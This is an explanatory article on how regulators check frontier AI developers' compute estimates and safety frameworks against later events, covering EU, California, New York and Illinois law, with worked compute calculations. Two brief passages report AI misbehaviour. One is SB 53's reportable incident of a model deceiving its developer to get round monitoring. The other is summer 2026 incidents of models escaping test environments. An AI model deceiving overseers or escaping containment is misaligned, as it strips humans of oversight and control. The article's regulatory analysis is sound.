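# How Regulators Check AI Developers' Compute and Safety Plans Against What Happens

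## What is filed, and what it means to check it

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Much of it relies on companies telling a public authority or the public, before they train or release a model, how much computation it will take, which dangers they expect and what they will do about them. California and the European Union now make some of these filings compulsory. A regulator who receives a filing has to find out whether the company kept to its plan, whether its expectations came true and whether it left anything out.

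*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computation to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), extends the term to a company that has begun a training run and intends to use enough computation to qualify, so a company can come under the law before it has used that much.

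### Training compute

During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Legal thresholds are set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. Their estimate excludes staff and experiments and uses a price assumption they call optimistic.

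Compute appeals to legislators because developers estimate it before training begins. A large run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so developers need the estimate for their own budgets. An outsider can verify the total afterwards because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, and testers have no standard method.

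Compute is only an indirect sign of danger, however. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss, the measure of error in its predictions, following patterns called scaling laws. A lower loss tends to bring new abilities, sometimes in jumps that nobody foresaw. How much harm those abilities do depends on who uses them and how well society can defend itself. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also rules out using a compute threshold to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

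The link between training compute and capability can be weak. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, yet it did better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training, the further training that follows the main run.

The same case makes the figure harder to define. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, partly because later stages usually added only around 1% to it. That reason has weakened because, according to Epoch AI, developers have since expanded post-training much faster than the main run. Epoch AI also raises the unsettled question of whether a small model's total should include the computation that went into a large model used to generate its training data. Unless the regulator specifies how to count, two honest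 developers could file different figures for the same model.

Some dangerous models need little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a specialised drug discovery tool that normally favours molecules with low toxicity. Researchers reversed that preference, and in less than six hours they had a list of tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. A model can also become more capable after training, when its operator lets it reason for longer or connects it to software tools. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute therefore cannot be the only basis for regulation, though it remains a useful pre-screen. A regulator can use an accurate compute figure to determine whether a threshold applies and still know very little about how dangerous the model is.

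### The two kinds of plan

A **compute plan** is a developer's advance statement of how much computation it expects to use, or how it will divide its computation between uses. The simplest is a notice that a coming training run will cross a threshold.

A plan for dividing computation covers more than the final training run. A developer also needs chips for trial runs, research and answering customers' requests, and the final run may be a small part of the total. According to an item in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, based on media reports, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments. A plan that listed only final runs would have omitted most of that capacity.

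A **safety framework** is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk.

- The developer names a dangerous ability and sets a threshold for it. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
- It tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training.
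- If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. These include security against theft of the weights and limits on what users can obtain from the model.
- If the safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release, or stops development.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the documents of twelve companies. All twelve contained safeguards for released models, but only nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. If a framework has no halting condition, a regulator can't check whether the company followed one, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

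### The documents that come later

Plans become checkable when something later exists to set beside them.

A developer publishes a **transparency report**, often called a "system card", when it releases a model. The report covers the model's tests and safeguards. California's statute also requires the largest developers to summarize in it the steps they took under their frameworks, which makes this report the closest match to the plan. Its weakness is that the same company writes both documents.

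**Incident reports** cover critical safety incidents, which are events that the law defines and requires developers to report. California's definition includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if either results in death or bodily injury. Bommasani and colleagues justify this kind of reporting by arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Regulators can also use the reports to learn whether a developer's predictions held up once people were using the model.

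**Records of computing use** include cloud bills and logs of how long chips ran. They matter because someone other than the developer may hold them. Ansari, drawing on earlier proposals, lists record-keeping and verification among the roles cloud companies could play. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. That protects trade secrets, but it also means that a bill alone will not show which model the chips were training. A developer that owns its data centres keeps its own records, so there is no cloud company to confirm them.

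### Three checks

A regulator can put these documents to three different uses.

| Check | What the regulator compares | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct check** | What the developer promised to do with what it did | Safety framework, transparency report, internal records, staff interviews |
| **Forecast check** | What the developer predicted with what happened | Risk assessments and compute estimates, set against incidents and measured compute |
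| **Completeness check** | What the developer reported with what it should have reported | Sources outside the filings, such as computing bills and whistleblowers |

An invented developer, Larkfield, shows why one check cannot stand in for another.

In January, Larkfield files notice of one large training run. In its safety framework, it commits to testing every model it plans to release for skill at breaking into computer systems, once during training and once before release. It also commits to having an outside firm repeat the tests and to holding back any model whose score reaches a stated level. In its risk assessment, Larkfield predicts that nobody without professional training will be able to break into a company's network with the model's help.

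Larkfield then does what it committed to do. The score stays below the stated level in every test, the outside firm gets the same result, and Larkfield releases the model in June with an accurate transparency report. In September, two teenagers with no training use the model to break into a hospital group's network. Larkfield also turns out to have trained a second model for its own engineers in the spring and filed nothing about it, though the model was large enough to need a notice.

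Larkfield passes the conduct check because it took every promised step on time, and an auditor with full access to the test records would confirm this. It fails the forecast check because two people did what Larkfield had predicted nobody like them could do. It also fails the completeness check because of the missing notice. Larkfield didn't break any promise in its framework by omitting the notice, since the framework covers only models meant for release. An auditor could therefore check every line of the framework without learning about the second model.

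The regulator should also respond to the two differently. The wrong prediction may involve no misconduct, and the sensible response is to find out why the tests missed the ability and change them. For the missing notice, the regulator needs to know whether Larkfield forgot to file it or concealed the run, and whether there are other unreported runs.

A developer can also fail the conduct check when nothing has happened to contradict its forecast. For example, it might skip half its promised tests and then have a year without severe harm. That year is weak evidence that the forecast was right, because severe harms are rare even when precautions are poor. The absence of harm also makes warnings hard to score. If a developer predicts a danger and adds a safeguard, and no harm follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the safeguard may have worked.

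Larkfield wrote "nobody", so one break-in was enough to refute the claim. If it had called such a break-in "unlikely", the regulator would have needed a series of similar predictions before it could say much about the developer's judgement.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which establish whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to mitigate the risks. A compliance review is a conduct check by an outside party. A forecast check supplies evidence for an adequacy review but cannot replace it, because a developer may predict a danger correctly and still plan to do too little about it.

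### Why a plan is harder to check than a finished product

Unlike an inspector testing a finished product, a regulator checking a plan may have neither an object to test nor a specification to test it against.

The specification may be too vague, and Homewood and colleagues give examples from three leading companies. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit" outside expert input before its final decisions, which is consistent with consulting nobody. Google DeepMind expected its concrete security measures to "evolve substantially". OpenAI called the thresholds in its first framework "speculative". A reviewer can spend time working out what such wording requires in practice, or report that compliance is impossible to determine. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments instead, in which the company names the condition that triggers an action. Some looseness may be justified, since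 nobody yet knows the best test for every danger and a rigid promise may bind a developer to a poor one. But the vaguer the promise, the less a reviewer learns from a conduct check that finds the company kept it.

A developer can also change its plan lawfully. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and California's law calls for regular review. Some developers make changes often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the changelog of a separate Anthropic framework, which shows changes to risk thresholds in March, June and July of this year. Many revisions are corrections or improvements. Regulators are concerned with material changes, which alter what a commitment binds the developer to do. If Larkfield had raised its stated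 level in May, a model that would have failed under the January text could have passed in June, and the company would still have followed its framework. The regulator therefore has to know which version was in force on the day of each decision, and to keep the earlier ones.

Then there is access. Homewood and colleagues write of an "inherent information asymmetry" between the people who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including the company's own board and many of its employees. They sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four kinds:

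- structural information about how the company means to govern itself, such as published policies and organisation charts;
- procedural information about how it puts those policies into practice, such as internal reports;
- operational information about whether staff follow the procedures, for which the reviewer has to interview them;
- technical information from the models, the code and the monitoring systems.

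Outsiders can read the published policies, but nearly everything else is inside the company. Giving reviewers access is risky because someone who can see how a developer protects its weights could leak the information a thief would need to steal them. Interviews are also limited, since employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation, worry about a confidentiality agreement, or have pay that depends on the release going ahead.

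## What the law makes developers file, and what regulators may demand

A regulator needs documents for any of the three checks, and the law determines which ones developers must submit without being asked. The regimes differ in what the developer files, when it files, who receives the filing, and what follows if the filing is false or the developer departs from it. In the European Union, the European Commission can also demand more documents and test a model itself. The American states depend much more on what developers publish or submit.

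### The EU's threshold notice

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes models with these capabilities as posing "systemic risk", its term for a danger of large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their providers to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

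Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must contain evidence of this, which in practice means a compute figure and an explanation of how the provider reached it. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

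*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. It argues that the present threshold captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the authorities can examine only a limited number of models properly. The number of notices to expect was uncertain. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, made for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

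### When a developer "knows" it will cross the threshold

The two-week period can start when the provider learns that a model will cross the threshold, but that knowledge builds up over months. Erben and colleagues identify six moments when the period could begin.

| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer has by then | Drawback for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, an approximate model size, the most compute it could use | The estimate is very uncertain |
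| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | A model design, a rough size, the amount of training data | The compute estimate is still rough |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from small trial runs | The developer may still change its method |
| Commitment of resources | A few days to 2 weeks before | A final configuration and reserved chips | There is little time to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | The first measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed large resources |
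| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final figure | It is too late for prevention |

An early notice gives the regulator more time, but the developer may not yet know what it will build. A company planning a data centre knows the maximum compute it could use, but may not know whether it will use it to train one very large model or several smaller ones. A notice at the end of training would give a precise compute figure, but the Commission would not learn of the model until it already existed.

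The researchers choose the point when the developer commits its resources, having settled the configuration and set the chips aside. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and can estimate the total compute with confidence, but has used little of it. The argument relies on the planning that such an expensive run requires. The researchers had limited public information about how developers work, and they present their timings as approximations.

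Those timings also vary within the study. Its table gives a range of a few days to two weeks before training, while its summary puts the final allocation of compute three to four weeks before. The difference matters because the Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after committing its chips. A developer that commits them four weeks ahead has to give notice at least two weeks before training starts, while one that commits them three days ahead can lawfully wait until the eleventh day of the run. The Commission would still be notified early in a run lasting several months, but it could not count on being notified before the run began.

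A notice at this stage contains little about danger, so the study recommends a fuller submission when training ends and another when the developer has finalised the model. For the first notice, it recommends that the provider supply:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training;
- how efficiently it expects the chips to run;
- its method of estimating compute and the assumptions behind it;
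- the shortest and longest training times it has planned for;
- a timetable with milestones and an expected completion date.

With these details, the Commission could compare the training run with the developer's forecast, as well as confirm that the model is above the threshold. If the run took twice the longest planned time, it could ask whether chips had failed or the developer had trained something larger. The study also mentions a more demanding check, in which the provider predicts the finished model's test results from early evaluations. A regulator could impose further requirements on a provider whose predictions proved inaccurate. Both ideas are recommendations from outside experts. The Act itself requires only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold.

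The chosen moment suits a training run with a clear beginning, but some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and its total compute builds up gradually. Erben and colleagues would then start the period when the provider commits to a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set time. If one company extends another's model, Erben and colleagues would add the two companies' compute together.

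### Documents the Commission has to request

Article 53 covers providers of all general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. Providers must draw up technical documentation and, on request, give the relevant parts to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computational resources used for training, the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the design of the model and its training process.

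This documentation records completed training, and the company may keep it in its files unless an authority asks for it. It helps with a completeness check because it also covers models whose providers claim to have stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Some developers of open-source models are exempt from parts of it. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement, those exemptions do not cover models classed as posing systemic risk.

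Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to a law firm's account, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. This helps with checking forecasts because the Commission can compare a company's claims about its model with test results that the company did not produce.

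Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 applies this limit to providers of general-purpose models, both for breaches of the main duties and for false answers to a request. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

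### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what a provider should write down about its risk management. Independent experts supplied much of that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

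A company that signs this chapter commits to two main filings. It writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office access to it, and to later versions, within five business days of confirming each one. By the time it places a model on the EU market, it also submits a model report giving its own account of how it followed the framework, what tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The versions the AI Office receives can contain more than the public ones.

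The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. Few other filings contain a dated prediction about capability. An assessor can later compare the estimate with the date the company first reports such a model, although the company's own tests would determine the tier.

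*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance by other means, so the AI Office may have to work from documents in a different form. If a signatory breaks a commitment in the Code, that matters legally as evidence that it has breached the Act.

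### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Providers have a transition period for models that were already on the market when the duties began, so what the Commission can enforce now depends partly on when a model was released.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models were among the recipients of this group. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal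 talks with the AI Office.

Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific because it explains how the Commission chose the companies, so the figure of 30 is poor evidence of how many developers face questions about safety. The Commission has not published the companies' names, and a request does not mean it has found a breach.

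The safety requests followed incidents over the summer in which AI models got out of their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would find it hard to use its power to evaluate models without such facilities or outside experts.

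The Commission also accepts information from outside the filings. A model provider's staff and contractors can use a secure inbox to submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. Help Net Security notes that the complaints tool for the general public does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Employees are the most promising source for checking whether filings are complete, because they are the most likely to know about an unreported training run.

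A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The requests show that the Commission is willing to ask questions, but it is not yet clear what it will do if an answer is unsatisfactory.

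### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the law does not settle how to treat computation spent on generating training data with another model.

The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using its models internally.

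Companies must comply with their own frameworks, so California can penalise them for breaking their promises. However, the statute lists only the subjects a framework must cover and lets the company decide what to say about them, so the state can prove little against a developer whose promises are vague. The law may therefore reward cautious drafting, although a company must publish even a weak framework, and customers and critics can read it.

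The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not define "material", so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies. The published framework can also be out of date for up to 30 days. Suppose Larkfield raised its danger threshold on 1 May, released a model on 20 May and published the change on 31 May. Anyone comparing the release with the framework on Larkfield's website on 20 May would have been reading the old text.

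Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework.

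A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. The statute exempts them from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with later events. The office could learn from a summary about Larkfield's second model, the one the company trained for its own engineers. But Larkfield has to summarize only the assessments it has made, so the summary would not mention the model if the company never assessed it.

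Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers theft of weights or loss of control that ends in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not have to cause injury, so reports of it can provide evidence before anyone is hurt.

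A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield's prediction that no untrained person could break into a network would be lawful if it rested on sound tests, even though two teenagers proved it wrong. If Larkfield's engineers had already watched a beginner do it, the same prediction could violate the ban. The state would need the company's internal records to tell which was true.

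The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

California's statute has no equivalent of the EU's Article 91. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must keep the redacted information for five years. The statute contains no procedure for the Office of Emergency Services to demand that information. The Attorney General would have to obtain it through powers in other laws or during a lawsuit.

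From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. The Joint Research Centre study raised the same difficulties for the EU, and changing the threshold would not remove them.

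### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she considered the original duties not specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

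Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until 2028, when annual independent audits become compulsory too.

Both states use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, its definition of a large developer and nearly all of its list of subjects that a framework must cover. They also copy the 30-day rule on changes and the ban on false statements. The main differences are in what the authorities receive and how quickly.

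| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks from 2028 |
| **Compute filing** | Threshold notice, with training records on request | None | None | None |
| **Authority that receives reports** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with incident reports also going to the Attorney General |
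| **Usual incident deadline** | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's period can also start when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company could dispute when it had enough facts, so an investigator would want its internal messages as well as the report.

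New York and Illinois both require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and update it sooner if the information changes materially. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The authority must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which makes it easy to notice if a company is missing. Neither state requires the statement to list models or training runs, so a missing model is not as easy to notice.

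Smaller differences in wording could affect a conduct check. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a California or Illinois framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. A company that wants to send its internal-risk summaries on a different schedule needs the authority's agreement in New York and Illinois, but can set a reasonable schedule itself in California. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would help officials compare many reports at once.

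Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models across the country. This is plausible for the public documents, because a company can publish one framework that satisfies every state. But incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to separate authorities, and no single office is certain to receive them all.

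### The federal reporting scheme that ended in 2025

The United States once began to require a stronger compute filing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed companies to tell the federal government about their work on very large models, including planned training. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois law uses the same threshold as the order, 10^26 operations.

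The order also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second, according to Erben and colleagues. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. Officials could still have used the two thresholds to check for missing reports, because they would have known which companies owned enough hardware for a reportable run. Another part of the order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and to report that training to the Secretary of Commerce.

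In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the duties on developers and cluster owners into a quarterly filing. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer.

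Officials could have used the repeated filings to check each company's plans against what it later did. A run that a company announced in January should have appeared as under way in a later report. If it had disappeared, the department could have asked whether the company had cancelled it, delayed it or split it into smaller runs. Over several years, officials would have seen how often each company carried out its plans. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, so the quarterly filings never produced such a record.

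### Threshold notices and compute plans

None of the four laws requires a full compute plan. The EU comes closest with its Article 52 notice, which can include an estimate of the compute a future run will use. The notice covers one model and one threshold, and the provider does not have to say how many other runs it expects or how it will divide its chips between experiments, training and customers. The Article 53 documentation includes actual training compute, so the Commission can compare the estimate with the final figure, but only for that model.

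The state laws do not require even a threshold notice. California's law covers a company from the start of a large enough training run, but the company does not have to report the run or how much compute it uses. The authorities may first learn of the model when the company publishes a transparency report. If Larkfield were subject only to California's law, it would break no rule by failing to give notice of the second model. The state would have no advance compute figure to test and no list of models to check for omissions.

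New York could go further without a new statute. The legislature gave the new office power to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The legislature's examples are reporting information after incidents, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks directly to the office. The list is open-ended, so the office could try to require developers to report planned training runs. A developer might object that only the legislature can impose so large a duty, especially since lawmakers left compute figures out of the filings they specified.

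## Checking declared compute and looking for undeclared runs

A compute figure comes from a short calculation, which a regulator can repeat if it has the inputs. Developers use two formulas, one based on the chips and the other on the model. The inputs come from different records, so a regulator can compare the two results with each other and with evidence from outside the company, such as cloud bills. These comparisons only help with runs that the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, the regulator has to know who owns or rents enough chips to carry one out.

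### The two formulas

The hardware formula takes the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed and reduces it to allow for the time they spent waiting:

**C = N × H × U × L**

- **C** is the training compute, in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of chips.
- **H** is the peak speed of each chip, in operations per second.
- **U** is utilisation, the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average.
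- **L** is the length of the run, in seconds.

Chip makers publish the peak speed, but it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Erben and colleagues put it at close to 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers roughly double the speed. A regulator that assumes the wrong format can therefore misjudge the peak speed by a factor of about two. Utilisation usually falls between 20% and 60% when developers train language models, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish.

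The model-size formula needs no information about hardware. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, it is:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

- **P** is the number of parameters, most of which are the model's weights.
- **D** is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

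The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should include only the parameters in use, or the estimate will be too high. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text, though this often makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

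The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use either method. A provider must record its assumptions and believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission applies the formulas to eight small models using details such as parameter counts and published chip-hours, so an outsider with the same details could do so too. Erben and colleagues would require every provider to report both estimates.

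### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield trains a dense model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The chips run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model has 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and trains on 26 trillion tokens (2.6 × 10^13).

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.6 × 10^13 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

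Electricity use provides a third check. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. A regulator still has to assume a utilisation rate to convert that energy into operations. The 60 gigawatt-hours correspond to about 43 million chip-hours, which would produce roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 9 × 10^25 at 60%. Both results are well above the EU's threshold. The check requires energy data detailed enough to separate the training run from everything else in the building.

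Now suppose Larkfield had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. That figure would be about seven times too low, and the regulator would have to decide how to interpret the discrepancy.

Honest estimates of the same run can differ by up to a factor of two. When researchers compared the two methods on 23 models, the results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's own estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Larkfield's sevenfold gap is too large to be ordinary estimation error but is below the tenfold threshold.

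The tenfold test is too generous on its own. A developer could train a model with almost 10^26 FLOP, declare slightly less than 10^25 and still pass. Erben and colleagues would also count a conflict with other information the provider has disclosed, and would let the regulator demand a detailed justification. The Commission's 30% margin is much stricter. It allows a true figure of up to about 1.2 × 10^25 for a declaration of 9 × 10^24. But the margin depends on the provider's best judgement, so a figure outside it could still be an honest mistake.

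The regulator will learn more from the inputs than from the size of the gap. For 20,000 chips to perform only 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, their utilisation would have to be below 6%, far outside the usual range. Larkfield might offer several explanations:

- **The chips were doing other work.** If they spent most of the 90 days on experiments or customers' requests, the activity logs should show it.
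- **The model is sparse.** With about 58 billion parameters in use for each token, the model-size formula would give 9 × 10^24. This would not explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.
- **Part of the training did not count.** Larkfield may have left out a phase because it misread the rules. The regulator can add the missing phase and see whether the figures then agree.

Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates into one official figure with a harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower number. If one estimate were 6.2 × 10^25 and the other 9 × 10^24, the result would be about 1.6 × 10^25. That is above the threshold but only a quarter of the true total, so the regulator should find out why the estimates differ before averaging them.

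Agreement between the estimates shows that the developer's figures are consistent with each other, but not necessarily that they are accurate, because the developer supplies the inputs for both and could falsify them to match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot reliably expose fraud.

A regulator can get some independent evidence from the finished model. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, so the regulator can roughly estimate the training compute from test results. If Larkfield's model did far better than others declared at 9 × 10^24, the regulator would have reason to ask questions. The result would not prove the declaration false, because better data or training methods can have the same effect, as GPT-5 showed.

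### What cloud providers' records add

Cloud companies record both the chip-hours each customer uses and how the customer's chips are connected. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could use such records to recognise large-scale training as well as measure its compute. For example, a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for three months is probably training a large model, because a company answering users' requests can spread the work over smaller sites.

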